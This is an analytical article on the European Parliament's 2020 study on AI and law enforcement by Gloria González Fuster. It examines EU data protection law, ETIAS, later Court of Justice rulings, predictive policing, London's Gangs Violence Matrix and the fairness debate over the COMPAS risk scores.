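# The European Parliament's 2020 Study on Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement

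## What the study is and how it came to be written

Gloria González Fuster's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* is a study of how artificial intelligence (AI) in policing, criminal justice and border control affects the rights that European Union law guarantees. González Fuster, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote it for the European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), and Parliament published it in July 2020 with the subtitle *Impact on Fundamental Rights*. She argues that EU institutions had been debating AI mainly as a question of markets and consumer trust. She also argues that the data protection law they relied on allows exceptions for law enforcement, so the EU might need legislation specific to this field.

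### Whose view it gives

González Fuster co-directs LSTS, a research group at her university that works on law, science and technology. The catalogue European Sources Online also lists a 2018 work by her and Marco Stefan on how authorities obtain electronic data across borders in criminal cases. According to LSTS, Parliament's Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs commissioned the 2020 study at LIBE's request.

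Policy departments are Parliament's research offices. Their staff write briefings and analyses for the committees and also hire outside experts. According to the European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees*, they hire experts when a committee's coordinators, the members who speak for each political group, decide they want a study. The experts generally present the study at a committee meeting. Parliament has since reorganized these offices, and a department for Justice, Civil Liberties and Institutional Affairs now serves LIBE.

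González Fuster wrote the study for LIBE, on a subject the committee requested, but the conclusions are hers rather than Parliament's. According to a disclaimer near the front, the author is solely responsible for the opinions, which do not necessarily represent Parliament's official position. No member of the European Parliament (MEP) voted on the text, so it is inaccurate to write that "the European Parliament found" something in July 2020.

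Parliament expresses its views by voting on resolutions, and on this subject it did so through an own-initiative report. Committees spend much of their time amending laws proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under Rule 55 of the European Parliament's rules of procedure (2025), a committee may also, with permission from the Conference of Presidents (Parliament's president and the group leaders), draw up a report on a matter in its field that nobody has referred to it. Once the full Parliament adopts such a text, it becomes Parliament's position but is not legally binding.

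MEPs write own-initiative reports because they cannot formally propose laws. Maurer and Wolf (2020) call these reports a widely underestimated tool for bringing the Commission into line with Parliament's priorities. The policy department that commissioned the AI study also commissioned theirs, and published it in July 2020. The conclusion suits Parliament, which paid for the study, but the researchers drew it from Parliament's practice since 1993.

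While González Fuster was writing the study, the European Parliament's LIBE committee was already working on a report, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*. Its rapporteur, or lead author, was Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian MEP from the Socialists and Democrats group, and the resulting resolution passed in October 2021. González Fuster writes that debates about AI generally treat policing as an afterthought, and mentions the draft report as almost the only exception.

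### Brussels in early 2020

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for the Commission presidency, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. On 19 February 2020 the Commission instead published only a white paper, a document in which it sets out policy options and invites comments.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) supports much of González Fuster's complaint. In the first nine pages, the Commission deals mostly with investment, research centres, skills and small firms, and presents the police as another public service that AI could equip with useful tools. It waits until it discusses regulation to single out law enforcement and the judiciary as areas where AI may affect citizens' rights most directly.

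Earlier drafts had gone further. Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, reported on 17 January that Bloomberg had obtained a draft with binding requirements for "high-risk" sectors such as healthcare and transport. According to infolaw's *Divergence from EU*, the draft described a ban on the use of facial recognition in public spaces by public or private actors. The ban would last for a fixed period, perhaps three to five years, to allow time to develop a sound way to assess the effects and manage the risks. The Commission had dropped the idea by 21 January, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The Irish Times reported in *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech* that a February draft left any ban to the member states.

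Industry leaders disagreed about a ban. Reuters' *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared a ban to using a cleaver instead of a scalpel, while Sundar Pichai, who ran Google's parent company Alphabet, supported one. The published White Paper contained no moratorium, and Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* records that critics attacked the Commission for this the same day. The Commission only invited debate on which circumstances, if any, might justify remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

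González Fuster covers this episode in a single sentence, describing it as rumours of a possible general ban. But several newsrooms had seen the text. It described a moratorium with an end date while work on safeguards went ahead, which is narrower than a general ban.

LIBE held a hearing on AI in criminal law on the afternoon of 20 February, one day after the White Paper came out. The European Parliament's *MEPs to look into Artificial Intelligence in criminal law on Thursday* lists speakers including people from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, a United Nations crime research institute and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Wahl (2020), in *EP LIBE*, reports that the hearing covered facial recognition, risk assessment and predictive policing, which means using data to forecast where crimes will happen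 or who will be involved. Panellists said that AI was already commonly used to process voices, but they were more worried about its use on faces because of poor data and bias against ethnic groups.

Jan Kleijssen gave a keynote for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The published text, Kleijssen (2020), in *LIBE Public Hearing “Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law”*, still contains a bracketed reminder to adapt one passage to the White Paper, a sign of how fast things were moving that week. He wanted a binding international convention on AI. In discussing scores that estimate whether an offender will reoffend, he said the scientific community was divided over whether it is right to attribute the characteristics of a statistical group to one person.

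### Scope and definition

The study covers the same themes as the hearing and adds several. After an introduction and a chapter on EU law, González Fuster surveys predictive policing, facial recognition, AI in criminal justice and AI at borders. She then examines the affected rights and reviews EU policy, including EU spending on AI research. She devotes a chapter to the Covid-19 pandemic because location data and contact records that governments gather for health reasons could later reach the police. The study ends with recommendations and an annex comparing the two main data protection laws.

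She deliberately uses the Commission's broad definition of AI as a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power. She chose it because lawyers and officials had been arguing for years about "big data", "automated decision-making" and "algorithmic discrimination", and a narrow definition would have separated those arguments from the new debate about AI.

The study defines AI widely enough to include the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU was still building in 2020. Visitors who need no visa apply online, and the system compares their answers with police and border databases and with a set of risk indicators, which may include level of education and type of job. If an indicator matches, an official has to assess the case individually. This procedure doesn't require software that learns from examples, and EU lawmakers seldom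 used the term AI for such systems. González Fuster still includes ETIAS, which seems right for a study of rights, since a wrongly flagged traveller has the same problem whatever the technology. But because the definition is so wide, not all her findings apply to every system. For example, an authority that keeps a fixed list of indicators secret could choose to publish it, but even the developer of a large trained model may be unable to explain a particular result.

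González Fuster leaves out the use of AI by criminals, as the European Commission did in the White Paper. Kleijssen, by contrast, opened with automated attacks on computer systems, blackmail with faked videos, and offenders who become harder to identify, and he concluded that investigators needed more efficient tools. The exclusion is defensible in a study of what the state may do to individuals. But European courts weigh the intrusion against the threat when they decide whether a police measure is necessary and proportionate, and González Fuster writes rather little about the threat.

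### What desk research can show

González Fuster drew on legislation, policy papers, court rulings and reports by regulators, academics, companies and campaign groups, focusing on EU law. She collected no new data. She also did not try to cover everything; the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had by then compiled almost 300 AI policy initiatives from 2016 to 2020.

This is the right method for the legal half of her argument, because statutes and judgments are public and anyone who doubts her reading can check it. Desk research can also establish that a system exists, that somebody sued over it and what the court decided, but it can establish how many European police forces use such systems, how often the systems err or whether they reduce crime only if someone else has already measured it. González Fuster states that AI in law enforcement "is already a reality" and, in her last chapter, that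 its deployment is "still embryonic to some extent". Both statements may well be true, but she bases them on examples rather than a count.

She used reports where they helped to illustrate trends and controversies, so her examples are weighted towards systems that had already run into trouble. Tools that work well attract few lawsuits, as do tools whose harm nobody has noticed. Many of her most detailed cases are American or British. The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, although EU data protection law continued to apply there until the end of that year.

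She comes closest to first-hand evidence in the pages on research funding, for which she searched the websites of EU-funded security projects for their published results. TENSOR, a project on early detection of terrorist activity and recruitment online, had ended in November 2019. In July 2020 its site listed four public documents, but she could not download any of them, and none dealt with the legal and ethical framework. She found no public documents at all for CONNEXIONS, a project on predicting and preventing crime. Readers can repeat these small checks, which support her complaint about transparency more directly than a citation would.

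### The rights and the two data laws

The yardstick throughout is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, the EU's bill of rights. It has the same rank as the EU treaties, so EU legislation must comply with it, and so must national authorities when they apply EU law. González Fuster examines these Charter rights:

| Right | Charter article |
|---|---|
| Respect for private and family life | 7 |
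| Protection of personal data | 8 |
| Freedom of expression and information | 11 |
| Freedom of assembly and association | 12 |
| Non-discrimination | 21 |
| Rights of the child | 24 |
| Effective remedy and fair trial | 47 |

The first two overlap, and the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's older treaty, treats data protection as part of private life. *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided a week before the LIBE hearing, shows why a stored photograph can raise both issues. The authorities had kept a convicted man's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. At first, it seems, the photograph could not be searched by facial recognition, but the police could later transfer it to a database that allowed this. The court found the retention disproportionate. Facial recognition also affects freedom of expression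 and assembly, because it can be used to identify everyone at a demonstration who would otherwise be anonymous in the crowd.

González Fuster notes that more minors had begun to join demonstrations, notably over the climate, and that police monitoring would therefore reach them. She also discusses a suggestion by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that facial recognition could help to find missing children. She objects that it is very unclear how the police could do this without interfering disproportionately with the rights of all the other children.

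A government may limit most of these rights by law if the limit is necessary and proportionate, which depends on the details of each system. González Fuster does not apply this test to the systems one by one. She says she will not tie particular harms to particular technologies because the problems are intertwined. Her chapter on rights therefore surveys what can go wrong, but leaves open whether most of the systems she mentions are lawful.

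On 27 April 2016, the EU adopted two laws that give the right to data protection most of its practical content. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the general law on personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It binds companies and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive applies when police forces and other competent authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. As a directive, it takes effect through the laws each member state passes to implement it.

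Whether the GDPR or the directive applies depends on who is processing the data and for what purpose. A police force is under the directive when it analyses phone records in a burglary case, but under the GDPR when it pays its officers' salaries. The GDPR also covers research, even when the data come from the police. González Fuster faults the Commission for being unclear about this in its guidance to applicants for research funding. The two laws have similar but not identical safeguards, and both allow governments to restrict them.

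## Why the study doubted that data protection law was enough for policing

González Fuster builds her main argument on these differences and exceptions. She doesn't number the steps, but the argument has four premises:

1. AI can do especially serious harm to people's rights when police, courts or border guards use it.
2. The GDPR often doesn't apply to their work, and where it does, governments may restrict the rights in it.
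3. The Law Enforcement Directive, which often applies instead, gives people weaker protection.
4. Ethics guidelines don't fill the gap.

*Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* concludes that the EU should consider legislation specific to this field. It also recommends that lawmakers check whether they could fix the weaknesses without a new law, for instance by getting national regulators to apply the existing rules more consistently.

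Few people dispute that the stakes are high in policing, where misjudging someone can lead to a search or an arrest. González Fuster mostly relies on the agreement among European expert bodies to make this point. One of them, the German government's Data Ethics Commission, thought the law might have to ban some algorithms from the courts.

### How far the GDPR reaches

In 2020 much of the debate about AI and data protection focused on Article 22 of the GDPR. This article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example. The Commission cited Article 22 when it discussed the future of AI in Europe.

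González Fuster thinks the GDPR is the wrong place to start for policing, because the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead when police investigate a crime. Even where the GDPR does apply, Article 23 lets EU and national lawmakers restrict many of its rights, including those in Article 22, if this is necessary and proportionate for fighting crime or protecting public security.

The study's Czech example shows how easily governments can make large exceptions to GDPR rights. Under a 2019 law, an organisation may postpone its response to someone who invokes those rights if, for example, the prosecution of a crime is at stake. It only has to notify the data protection authority, and courts don't even have to do that. By 2020 most member states had made some use of Article 23, which allows such exceptions, but there was no official overview of how they had used it, so nobody knew how much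 protection people had lost.

Lawyers also disagreed over whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or only gives people a right that they have to invoke. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in their joint guidelines. The study cites a 2019 survey which found that most people in the EU had never heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions.

### What the directive leaves out

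The annex to the study compares the two laws on profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The main differences are these:

| Safeguard | GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about profiling | Organisations must tell people about profiling and its consequences. For decisions under Article 22, they must also explain the logic involved. | No equivalent duty |
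| Getting a copy of one's data | Article 15 requires organisations to provide a copy. | People have a right of access, but a summary can be enough. |
| Objecting | Article 21 lets people object to profiling for public tasks or for an organisation's legitimate interests. | No equivalent right |
| Contesting an automated decision | Article 22 lets people ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. | Article 11 requires at least human intervention. Only the preamble mentions contesting the decision. |
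| Impact assessment before high-risk processing | Article 35 requires one. Organisations must ask for the views of those affected where appropriate. | Article 27 requires one, with no duty to ask those affected. |

Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit decisions that software makes alone if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. But the prohibition does not apply if an EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A parliament could therefore let software select people for extra checks without any officer's involvement, as long as those people could ask for a human to step in.

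Article 22 of the GDPR has the same seemingly large loophole. It also allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly agreed, and the directive has neither exception. The directive is also stricter in other ways. Its Article 11 prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health, a rule that González Fuster mentions only by citing the directive's preamble. Article 25 requires police forces to keep logs of who consulted or changed data.

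So her claim that the directive protects people less is right about what they can find out and do for themselves, but much less clearly right about what the police may do. These weaker rights still matter, since people can hardly challenge a profile they don't know about. Police have a good reason for some secrecy, because a suspect who learns of an investigation may destroy evidence. She cites a partial solution from the European Court of Human Rights, which is for authorities to notify people afterwards, once this would no longer defeat the purpose of the surveillance.

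### One traveller's application to ETIAS

González Fuster uses ETIAS, the travel authorisation system, to show how the laws work together. A Brazilian nurse who wants to spend two weeks in Lisbon, for example, fills in an online form that asks for details such as her date and place of birth, nationality, parents' first names, home address, education and occupation. The central system compares her answers with EU databases on wanted people, visas, asylum and border crossings, and with Europol and Interpol data. It also checks a watchlist of people whom the authorities suspect of having committed terrorist offences or other serious crimes, or expect to commit them in future.

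Next, an algorithm compares her with the risk indicators. Staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, create these by combining age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and type of job. They base the indicators on a list of risks that the Commission defines from evidence such as overstay statistics. If many young nurses from her city had overstayed, an indicator might match her even though she has never broken a rule.

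If nothing matches, the system automatically grants the authorisation. If something does, Frontex staff check whether the match is genuine and, if it is, pass the case to officials in the responsible member state. Those officials are not allowed to refuse the applicant automatically because of a risk indicator. If they do refuse, the applicant can appeal in that country.

Several data protection laws apply along the way:

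| Step | Who handles the data | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the application and checking matches | Frontex and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large databases | Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions |
| Assessing immigration and border risks | National officials | GDPR |
| Assessing the risk of terrorism or serious crime | National authorities responsible for fighting these crimes | Law Enforcement Directive |
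| Granting or refusing the authorisation | National officials | GDPR |
| Searching the records later in a terrorism or serious crime case | National police | Law Enforcement Directive |
| The same search by Europol | Europol | Europol Regulation |

A single refusal can therefore involve three laws. When the nurse applies, the authorities must tell her how to see, correct, complete or erase her data, or restrict its use. González Fuster points out that they don't have to include her rights to object to profiling or to challenge automated decisions in the same notice. González Fuster also worries about discrimination because, although Frontex may not base indicators on ethnicity or religion, it may use education and occupation, which can differ between ethnic groups.

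ETIAS is a good example of how hard it can be for people to work out their rights. It is a weaker example of software making decisions about people, because the system acts alone only when it approves an application. How much the human check helps will depend on whether officials really question the system's matches, and nobody can measure this yet because ETIAS hasn't started. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) reported in October that ETIAS had no confirmed launch date. The EU had promised a start in the last quarter of 2026 but removed this from the official website, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*.

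### Whether ethics guidelines fill the gap

In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The experts wrote that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, but they chose not to address lawfulness. Their guidance on the other two qualities consists of seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and transparency.

González Fuster finds no solid reason in the guidelines for leaving out the law, especially as the experts say they want AI to respect human rights. She also objects that the experts use "fundamental rights" sometimes for rights that people can enforce in court and sometimes for moral entitlements that everyone has whatever the law says. The requirement on privacy overlaps with the GDPR, so readers could mistake a legal duty for good practice. She thinks the Commission added to the confusion by welcoming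 the guidelines without mentioning that they left out the law.

She had seen the same confusion in EU research funding, where ethics reviewers could make a grant conditional on following particular GDPR provisions that the researchers already had to follow.

A defender of the guidelines could answer that the experts said openly that they weren't giving legal advice, and that they assumed developers would obey the law. Ethics can also help decide whether a police force ought to use a system that the law allows. Developers could start working on the seven requirements in 2019, five years before the EU adopted its AI Act, whose preamble recalls them as non-binding principles.

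These are fair answers to the charge of confusion, but they don't help someone the police have wrongly singled out, because nobody can sue over a breach of a voluntary guideline. González Fuster makes this point in her recommendations, and it is enough for her argument even if the guidelines were useful and weren't written to avoid regulation.

### Cases in which existing law stopped a system

González Fuster herself describes several cases in which regulators and courts stopped practices, which suggests that the existing law is not very weak.

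Two of the cases concern facial recognition in schools. In August 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor for using it to record pupils' attendance. In February 2020 a court in Marseille annulled a regional council's decision to test it at the entrances of two high schools. The municipality and the council both relied on consent, and both failed because pupils aren't really free to refuse their school. The French judges also criticised the lack of an impact assessment.

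These cases show that the GDPR can work, but they reveal little about policing. Police usually act under legal powers, so they don't need consent. The Swedish authority that fined the municipality had also approved certain police uses of facial recognition.

Other cases were closer to law enforcement. A Belgian data protection authority halted facial recognition cameras at Zaventem airport, and in 2019 the EDPS temporarily banned the EU's asylum office from producing reports based on social media monitoring. Both systems lacked a legal basis. Requiring one is useful against improvised projects, but a government can often meet the requirement by passing a law.

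The Netherlands had passed legislation for SyRI, a fraud detection system. SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, and reported on people who seemed worth investigating. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government hadn't disclosed how the risk model worked or which facts could raise someone's risk, so people couldn't defend themselves. The judges also saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, for example based on immigrant background.

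The Dutch SyRI ruling is the best counterexample to González Fuster's argument. The judges drew on GDPR principles such as transparency, but based their ruling on the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the police. They did not decide whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Still, the SyRI legislation had been in force since 2014, and it took a coalition of campaign groups to bring the case.

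### What the EU Court has added since 2020

When the study came out, the Court of Justice of the EU was considering case C-817/19, in which a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged Belgium's law implementing a 2016 directive on air passenger data. Under the directive, airlines send booking data to national units, which check all passengers against databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals.

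The Court had already considered similar checks in a 2017 opinion on a planned agreement with Canada. It said the criteria should be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and that a human should re-examine every match before anyone acted against a passenger.

On 21 June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the 2016 directive on air passenger data but interpreted it narrowly. For example, governments may not keep the data of all passengers for five years, and may only screen all flights within the EU if they face a genuine terrorist threat. The directive requires the criteria for screening passengers to be pre-determined, and the judges held that they aren't if a self-learning system can change them without human intervention. They reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged someone, who would then have no effective way to challenge the result. They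 noted that human checks in 2018 and 2019 had shown that at least five in six of the people flagged were false matches.

González Fuster thought this kind of protection was missing, but the Court derived it from existing law and the Charter. Its ruling on self-learning systems, however, depended partly on the word "pre-determined" in a law about passenger data, and the Law Enforcement Directive has no such wording. The judgment therefore weakens her claim that existing law falls short, but supports her view that police systems need specific rules.

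The SCHUFA case, C-634/21, concerned a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it.

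If the same reasoning applied to the police, a risk score that officers nearly always followed could count as an automated decision, even with an officer formally in charge. This argument is plausible because Article 11 has similar wording. But SCHUFA concerned only the GDPR, and a law could still authorise such a score.

In February 2025 the Court went further in case C-203/22, which concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach a particular result. This right comes from the GDPR's rules on access, and the directive has no matching provision, so in this respect the gap González Fuster described has grown.

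The Court has strengthened the directive too. In case C-333/22, a Belgian man couldn't get a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. He wanted to see his police data, but Belgian law only let a supervisory body check it for him, and that body told him little more than that it had done so. In November 2023 the Court ruled that people in his position must be able to challenge the outcome of such a check in court.

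### Plans to change Article 22

González Fuster passed on a warning that the debate over automated decisions might lead to a revision that lowered the GDPR's standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed Article 22 would have listed the situations in which software may decide alone, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. It would also have let companies use automated decisions for contracts even where a human could have made the decision.

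Member states resisted the change to Article 22. Their first compromise draft, in March 2026, removed it, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed its position on the package on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that negotiations will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, probably in February 2027. For now, Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording.

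The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* doesn't list the Law Enforcement Directive among the laws that the package would amend. Even if the package passes, the directive will still give people no right to object to police profiling.

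## Bias and fair trial in predictive policing, risk scoring and facial recognition

People can't object to police profiling, and how much that matters depends on how often the tools single out the wrong people and what those people can do about it. González Fuster addresses both questions mainly with examples. Most have held up, but within weeks of the study's publication an appeal court overturned one of the rulings she cites.

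### Forecasting places and people

She divides predictive policing into four types, following an American classification from 2013:

| What police try to predict | A typical use |
|---|---|
| Places and times with a higher risk of crime | Planning patrols |
| People likely to offend or reoffend | Watching or visiting them |
| Profiles that resemble past offenders | Narrowing down suspects |
| People or groups likely to become victims | Offering protection |

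Forecasts of where crime will happen may use no personal data, but they can still harm the people who live in those places. Police records depend partly on where officers looked for crime, so forecasts based on them can repeat old patterns of policing.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing. Police patrolled the first more heavily in the past, so they recorded 60 offences there and 40 in the second. Software that learns from these records recommends sending 60% of patrols to the first district. If officers record offences in proportion to the time they spend in a place, next year's figures are again 60 and 40, and the forecast looks correct. If the police instead send every spare patrol to the top-ranked district, the gap grows each year although the amount of dealing hasn't changed. This feedback loop is strongest for offences that officers discover themselves, and weaker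 for offences like burglary, which victims report wherever the patrols are.

González Fuster takes the argument from American researchers, some of whom studied police forces with a history of racially biased or unlawful practices. The researchers make a good case that the feedback loop can happen, but not that it is large. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the loop by running an algorithm published by researchers at PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts, on police records of drug crimes from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

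A field trial in Los Angeles was more reassuring. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues reported no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed a human analyst's forecast. But two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and the analysts may have had the same bias as the software. The trial therefore suggests that the algorithm was no worse than existing practice, but not that it was fair.

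### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

González Fuster's discussion of predictions about individuals relies largely on the Gangs Violence Matrix, a London police database from 2012. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers could add someone if reliable intelligence from more than one source identified them as a gang member. Officers scored people on evidence of violence and weapons offences and on police intelligence, then graded them red, amber or green. The grade could reflect the harm a person might do or their risk of becoming a victim.

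Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the Metropolitan Police's gangs database in 2018 and served an enforcement notice that November. According to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, the database had a valid purpose, but the police used it unlawfully because they didn't properly distinguish victims from offenders and shared the data too widely. After a separate review for the mayor, the police cut the number of people in the database by 31% to 2,676, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor's intervention of Met gangs matrix*.

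In 2021, the year after the study came out, Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST sued the police over the database. The police settled in November 2022, days before the hearing. *Escaping the Matrix* (Ffrench and Whitfield, 2024) quotes their concession that the database had breached the right to private life. Until October 2022 the database had no clear, published and enforceable policies, and the police couldn't show that it was proportionate. They did not admit racial discrimination. Before the settlement they had refused to confirm or deny whether anyone was on the list, so people couldn't challenge an entry or find out whether a landlord or college had seen it.

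The Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2025) confirmed to Parliament in *Gangs* that the police stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and deleted the data a year later. They replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people on their offences. According to Ffrench and Whitfield, who campaigned against the Matrix, the police don't share the new list with partner agencies. About 79% of the people on the Matrix were Black, compared with 67% of those on its replacement in May 2024. These shares don't prove discrimination without a comparison with the racial makeup of the people who commit serious violence. Police records are the obvious source for that comparison, but they may have the same bias.

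The Metropolitan Police defended the Matrix with figures on 7,000 people listed on it. These people's recorded offences rose before officers added them, fell sharply while they were on the list and kept falling after they came off. This is weak evidence that the list worked. Officers tended to add people when their offending was at its worst, so it would probably have fallen anyway, and some may have been in prison. To show that the list reduced offending, the police would have needed to compare these people with a similar group who weren't on it.

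Ffrench and Whitfield call the Matrix just a spreadsheet, so we can learn little from it about modern AI, but it supports the study's concern about secret scores. Existing law stopped the abuse, but only twelve years after the database began.

### What ProPublica found about COMPAS

Some risk scores are only advisory. Police in Durham, in northern England, introduced one in 2017 to estimate whether people in custody would reoffend, and officers were to treat it as one factor among several. Other scores in effect determine the outcome, which was the issue in the SCHUFA case.

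The best-known criminal risk score is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed in the United States. González Fuster writes that ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found black defendants almost twice as likely as white ones to be deemed at risk of offending. This claim, which she took from a British report, is too broad, because the original finding concerned only defendants who did not go on to reoffend.

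For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched these with criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they treated everything from 5 upwards as "higher risk". They reported these results for 7,214 people, including the following two groups:

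| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Had a higher-risk score and reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe defended COMPAS with figures like those in the last row, which show that a higher-risk score was about equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica replied that this was the perspective of judges who used the scores, and that the tool looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

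Both sides had their arithmetic right. Imagine a tool that catches 60% of reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people, and is right in 60% of its flags in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| People it wrongly flags | 200 | 80 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| **Share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags** | **40%** | **10%** |

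The difference comes entirely from the number of reoffenders in each group. If *p* is the share of people who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *v* the share of its flags that are right, then:

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

The last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first is 1 in group A but only 0.25 in group B.

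A better tool could wrongly flag only 10% of non-reoffenders in group A, or 50 people, while still catching 300 reoffenders. But then about 86% of its flags in group A would be correct, compared with 60% in group B, so a judge would have to interpret the same flag differently for each group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes of this kind, its developer can't equalise all three measures.

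ProPublica's numbers therefore don't show that Northpointe built COMPAS to treat black defendants worse. But Northpointe's answer doesn't settle whether courts should use COMPAS. If a flag can keep someone in jail, the people wrongly flagged bear most of the harm, and a legislator could reasonably care more about them than about whether a flag means the same thing for black and white defendants. The data also record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the recorded difference in reoffending comes from policing.

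*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data. The journalists had kept some reoffenders whom they had followed for less than two years, but removed comparable people who hadn't reoffended. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake lowers the share of flags that were right, but the central finding stands because the error rates in the first two rows of ProPublica's results barely change.

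### What a defendant needs to contest a score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The risk-scoring software COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Northpointe, the software's developer, treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the software had weighed his answers.

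In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and argue that other facts made the score wrong. But it held that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Reports with COMPAS scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017) records.

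These warnings are better than nothing, but they don't help a judge decide how much to discount a particular score. An expert for Loomis testified that the court didn't know which population COMPAS had compared him with.

González Fuster also cites a juvenile case from Washington, D.C., in which the defence won. T.K., a 17-year-old who had pleaded guilty to robbery, expected probation. *Junk Science at Sentencing* (Sinha, 2021) recounts that, the day before sentencing, the parties received a report rating him a high risk for violence. Although the rating was formally only advisory, it led the prosecutor and the probation agency to change their recommendations and ask for him to be committed to the youth rehabilitation agency, which could have meant years in secure detention.

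It came from SAVRY, a checklist on which an evaluator rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high. T.K.'s lawyers and their expert found that the evaluator had counted some behaviour twice, miscounted the elevated factors and chosen a higher overall rating than her own data supported. The judge decided not to rely on the assessment. Comparing the two cases shows what a defendant needs:

| What helps to contest a score | Loomis | T.K. |
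|---|---|---|
| Seeing the information behind it | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing how that information produces the score | No | Yes |
| Good evidence on whether the tool works for similar people | No validation in Wisconsin | Two studies, one unpublished and one over 20 years old |
| An expert | Yes, but after sentencing | Yes, before the judge decided |
| A judge willing to exclude the score | No | Yes |

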